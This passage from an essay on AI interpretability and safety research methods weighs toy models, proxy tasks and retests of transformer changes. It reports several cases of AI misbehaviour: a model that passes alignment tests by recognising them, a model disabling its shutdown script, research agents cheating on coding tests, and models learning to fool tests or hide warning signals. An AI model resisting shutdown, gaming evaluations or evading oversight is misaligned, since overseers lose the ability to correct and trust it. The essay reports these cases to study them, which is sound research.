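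A possible compromise is to study a real model on a narrow set of inputs. The 2022 circuit, for instance, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". But this approach can be more misleading than studying a toy model. A real network stores many overlapping features, and some that affect the same components may be active only on other text. An explanation that fits the narrow inputs may therefore be wrong about what the components do. A toy network trained only on this task handles no other text, so an explanation of it is more likely to be correct, though it may not apply to anything else.

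Researchers still need to study the real model to explain why it behaved strangely on a particular kind of prompt. They can also reduce the risk by trying a wider range of inputs, as Lieberum and colleagues did with Chinchilla's answer labels. More testing on a toy network cannot show whether its mechanism exists in a production model.

### Judging methods by proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed instead to judge a method by how well it does on a *proxy task*, a measurable task on a current model that should track progress towards a goal for future models. For a method meant to reveal hidden goals, the proxy task might be finding a goal that other researchers have planted in a model.

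The team's main example is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 per cent of the time, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The vector may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it created the problem it seemed to reveal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues doubt this but think it is important to check.

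They believe proxy tasks would have saved them time on SAEs. In 2024 they mostly tried to lower reconstruction error, without knowing how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. They learned more from practical tests, such as the comparison with linear probes described earlier.

The team also recommends trying simple methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

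Nanda, Engels and colleagues do not count toy models, GPT-2 Small or models with planted behaviours among the best places for open-ended exploration, because researchers can too easily study quirks that will not generalise. They still accept projects on such models if the goal and the proxy task are convincing, and several of their examples of good tasks use planted goals.

Critics object that this would discourage the most important discoveries. One critic, replying to the post, points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers cannot pursue both understanding and a score, because they end up prioritizing the score. Its example is natural language autoencoders, whose explanations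 nobody can trace to specific parts of an activation.

Proxy tasks can also give misleading results. A lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception, as the DeepMind team acknowledges. Similarly, the ranking of saliency-map methods reversed when researchers changed how they deleted pixels. The SAE results are a good reason to prefer practical tasks to reconstruction error, but researchers need several such tasks, designed in different ways.

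### Compute in place of taste

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have been the most effective by a large margin. Researchers who want quick improvements tend to build in human knowledge instead. Toy benchmarks use little compute, so they may favour the methods that fall behind when more compute is available. The data filters described earlier fit this pattern, since strict filtering helped the smallest models most.

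Sutton's argument gives more reason to doubt hand-built methods than to prefer one general method over another. It also concerns performance, and a laboratory can make a model more capable by adding compute without learning how to supervise it.

Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, and it expects the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. But in its own trial, AI agents that weren't given different starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Some agents also cheated. In a coding task, for example, one ran the code against tests to get the answers the strong model was supposed to predict. People caught and disqualified these entries, but each additional experiment is another chance for a faulty evaluation to pass something that doesn't work.

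### When a mechanism should recur

A researcher who finds a mechanism in one model needs a reason to expect it in others. Trott treats this as a sampling problem. Each model combines an architecture, starting parameters and training data, and researchers hope to learn about all possible combinations from the few they study. The available models are not a representative sample, because developers built them for particular research or commercial purposes.

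Trott proposes two signs that a mechanism is likely to be widespread. It should operate on the tokens the model processes, rather than on a concept people brought to the analysis, and it should clearly help with the task the model trains on. Induction heads meet both conditions, because copying a repeated sequence of tokens helps predict the next one. A mechanism for deceiving an overseer would be a much weaker candidate, since deception is a human concept and predicting text doesn't obviously require a dedicated mechanism for it.

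The evidence for predicting transfer this way is still thin. Trott compared how attention to the previous token developed over training in different models. The average correlation was 0.99 between runs of the same model size and 0.95 between different sizes, and correlations were higher for larger models. But any two quantities that rise once and then level off will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to predictions.

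Automated tools might make such predictions unnecessary by analysing every new model from scratch. Trott replies that a theory would still help describe what the models have in common. Developers also have a more practical reason to want a theory. They would like to know in advance which safety techniques will work on the next model, and a tool can only analyse a model that already exists.

### How often published improvements survive a retest

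Other areas of machine learning give a rough idea of how often promising methods hold up. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) retested dozens of proposed changes to the transformer and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. They used a baseline with 223 million parameters, kept the training settings almost entirely fixed, and measured performance on pretraining, three fine-tuning tasks and translation.

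Most of the changes that did help were small, such as a new activation function, or made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase used for the retest. Coding errors probably don't explain the failures. Narang and colleagues asked the developers of 12 methods to check the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed them. Fixed settings may have hurt some methods, so the researchers tried 25 configurations of one, the Universal Transformer. This lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the ordinary transformer's 2.182.

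In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) count about five meaningful improvements among the more than 40 changes in the 2021 study. They then tested 19 other changes, nearly all of them newer, on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The average score on 12 tests had a standard deviation of 0.2 points across repeated baseline runs, and six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that. But with 19 comparisons, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 62 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁹). After they corrected for this, two improvements remained. One of them, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three random seeds.

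The larger runs were otherwise encouraging, although the direction of the gains carried over better than their ranking. Seven changes that beat the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, some by less than the noise, completed training at 3 billion, and all seven beat it again. Their order changed, and the rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27, but seven single runs are too few to estimate it well. All seven comparisons at 3 billion used the same baseline run, but the smallest lead was 0.9 points, more than seed noise would explain if it was as large as at 1.2 billion.

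Two of the 2021 successes, the SwiGLU activation function and a simpler form of normalisation called RMSNorm, are now part of the standard design that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline, so a small-scale test correctly identified changes that developers later adopted widely.

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Over several years, papers had claimed large advances, but the improvements were marginal at best when the methods were compared fairly.

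These studies mostly test whether a gain holds up under new code, on new tasks and against a tuned baseline, so they don't isolate the effect of scale. Their counts also depend on which methods the researchers chose. A change to a transformer has to beat a design that thousands of people have refined, whereas a new safety technique may have no strong alternative to beat.

### What passing a small test is worth

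An invented example shows how to combine a base rate with a test result. Let *p* be the share of ideas that work at scale, *s* the chance that such an idea passes a small test, and *f* the chance that any other idea passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an idea works, given that it passed, is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 would work at scale. In the first column, the test has a weak baseline, and 40 per cent of the useless ideas pass. In the second, a strong baseline cuts this to 10 per cent. In the third, the baseline is equally strong, but many of the good ideas work only on large models, so just half of them pass.

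| | Weak baseline | Strong baseline | Strong baseline, many ideas need scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ideas that pass, out of 100 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Useless ideas that pass, out of 900 | 360 | 90 | 90 |
| Chance that an idea works if it passed | 20% | 50% | 36% |
| Chance that an idea works if it failed | 1.8% | 1.2% | 5.8% |

A better baseline raises the chance that a passing idea is good from 20 to 50 per cent, entirely by screening out more bad ideas. A second test that is equally strong and makes independent errors would raise it to 90 per cent for ideas that pass both. Repeating the first test on similar data would add much less, because an idea that passed by exploiting a quirk would probably do so again. The second test should therefore use a different model family and dataset as well as a larger model.

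Published methods have already passed their developers' own tests, so their success rate in retests corresponds to the third row of the table, not to the 10 per cent starting rate. In the 1.2-billion-parameter study, 6 of 19 changes (32 per cent) succeeded by the loosest standard and 1 of 19 (5 per cent) by the strictest. The weak-baseline figure of 20 per cent falls within that range.

The table also shows why running many experiments can't fully replace taste in choosing ideas. If agents generate ideas so freely that only 1 per cent of them would work, an idea that passes the strong test has an 8 per cent chance of working, instead of 50. Trying several versions of each idea and keeping the best also makes a pass weaker evidence. With three independent attempts per idea, the chance that a useless idea passes at least once rises from 10 to 27 per cent, and the chance that an idea that passes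 will work falls from 50 to 29 per cent.

Failure in a small test is usually strong evidence against an idea. In the first two columns, an idea that failed has less than a 2 per cent chance of working. Failure is weaker evidence in the third column, where the test rejects half of the good ideas. Some real methods may belong in that column. RDS+, for example, was worth its compute only when it selected several hundred thousand examples. Two changes that lowered scores in the study by Zhao and colleagues, HyperConnections and AttnRes, had been reported to work well in much larger models. It is unclear whether scale explains the difference, because the retest left out part of the original HyperConnections design.

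A large trial of a failed idea is worth its cost on average when the chance of success exceeds *K*/*V*, where *K* is the cost of the trial and *V* is the value of a working technique. If the technique would be worth 30 times the cost of its trial, the threshold is 3.3 per cent. At that threshold, ideas that failed the test in the third column would be worth retrying, but those that failed in the second would not. A researcher with a specific reason to expect a benefit from scale, such as a fixed overhead that matters less on a large model, can make that distinction before running the trial.

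### Where safety differs

Small models may not show the behaviour that a safety technique is meant to prevent. Researchers had discussed evaluation awareness for years, but according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, nobody saw it change a model's behaviour before 2025, apart from minor remarks about being tested. Until then, a small-scale test of a remedy had to plant the behaviour first. Minder and colleagues found that planted behaviour can be unusually easy to detect, so such a test may pass too many techniques. It may also reject some good ones that depend on abilities small models lack.

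A second difficulty is that a capable model can affect the result of its own test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all candidate models are safe and that safe models always pass. If 10 per cent of unsafe models also pass, a passing model has a 91 per cent chance of being safe. If unsafe models learn to recognise the test and 90 per cent of them pass, that chance falls to 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent before testing. A test that worked well on small models can therefore lose its value without any visible change in its results.

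Training against a warning signal creates a related problem. One respondent to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that many practical safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it, which rewards a model for hiding the signal. The post's author hopes that deeper understanding would at least reveal when a method is about to fail. Another respondent doubts that people can understand models that deeply, partly because of self-repair, in which other components compensate when a researcher switches one off. Toy models alone cannot settle this disagreement, because a network trained to find the second-largest number has no overseer to hide a signal from.

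The final test may also be unavailable or dangerous. A developer who doubts a data filter can train a large model with it and measure the result, and a failure wastes compute. But the decisive test of a technique for controlling systems more capable than their overseers comes when such a system is in use, and a failure then could cause serious harm or go unnoticed. The standard of evidence should therefore depend on the decision. A 6 per cent chance of success can justify another experiment, but even a 90 per cent chance may be too low for a developer to rely on a technique alone.

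Researchers can imitate some of the missing conditions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues suggest simulating a system whose outputs people can't reliably judge by forbidding investigators to read a current model's outputs and letting them show those outputs only to a weaker model. They recommend waiting on other problems. For example, they consider it extremely important to detect deception in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, but think too little is known about what those models will look like for the work to be productive now.

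Laboratories could also test their judgement by recording, before they train each new frontier model, which safety techniques they expect to keep working, and then publishing the results, including the failures. Over time, this would give researchers a success rate for safety techniques to use in place of one borrowed from transformer design.
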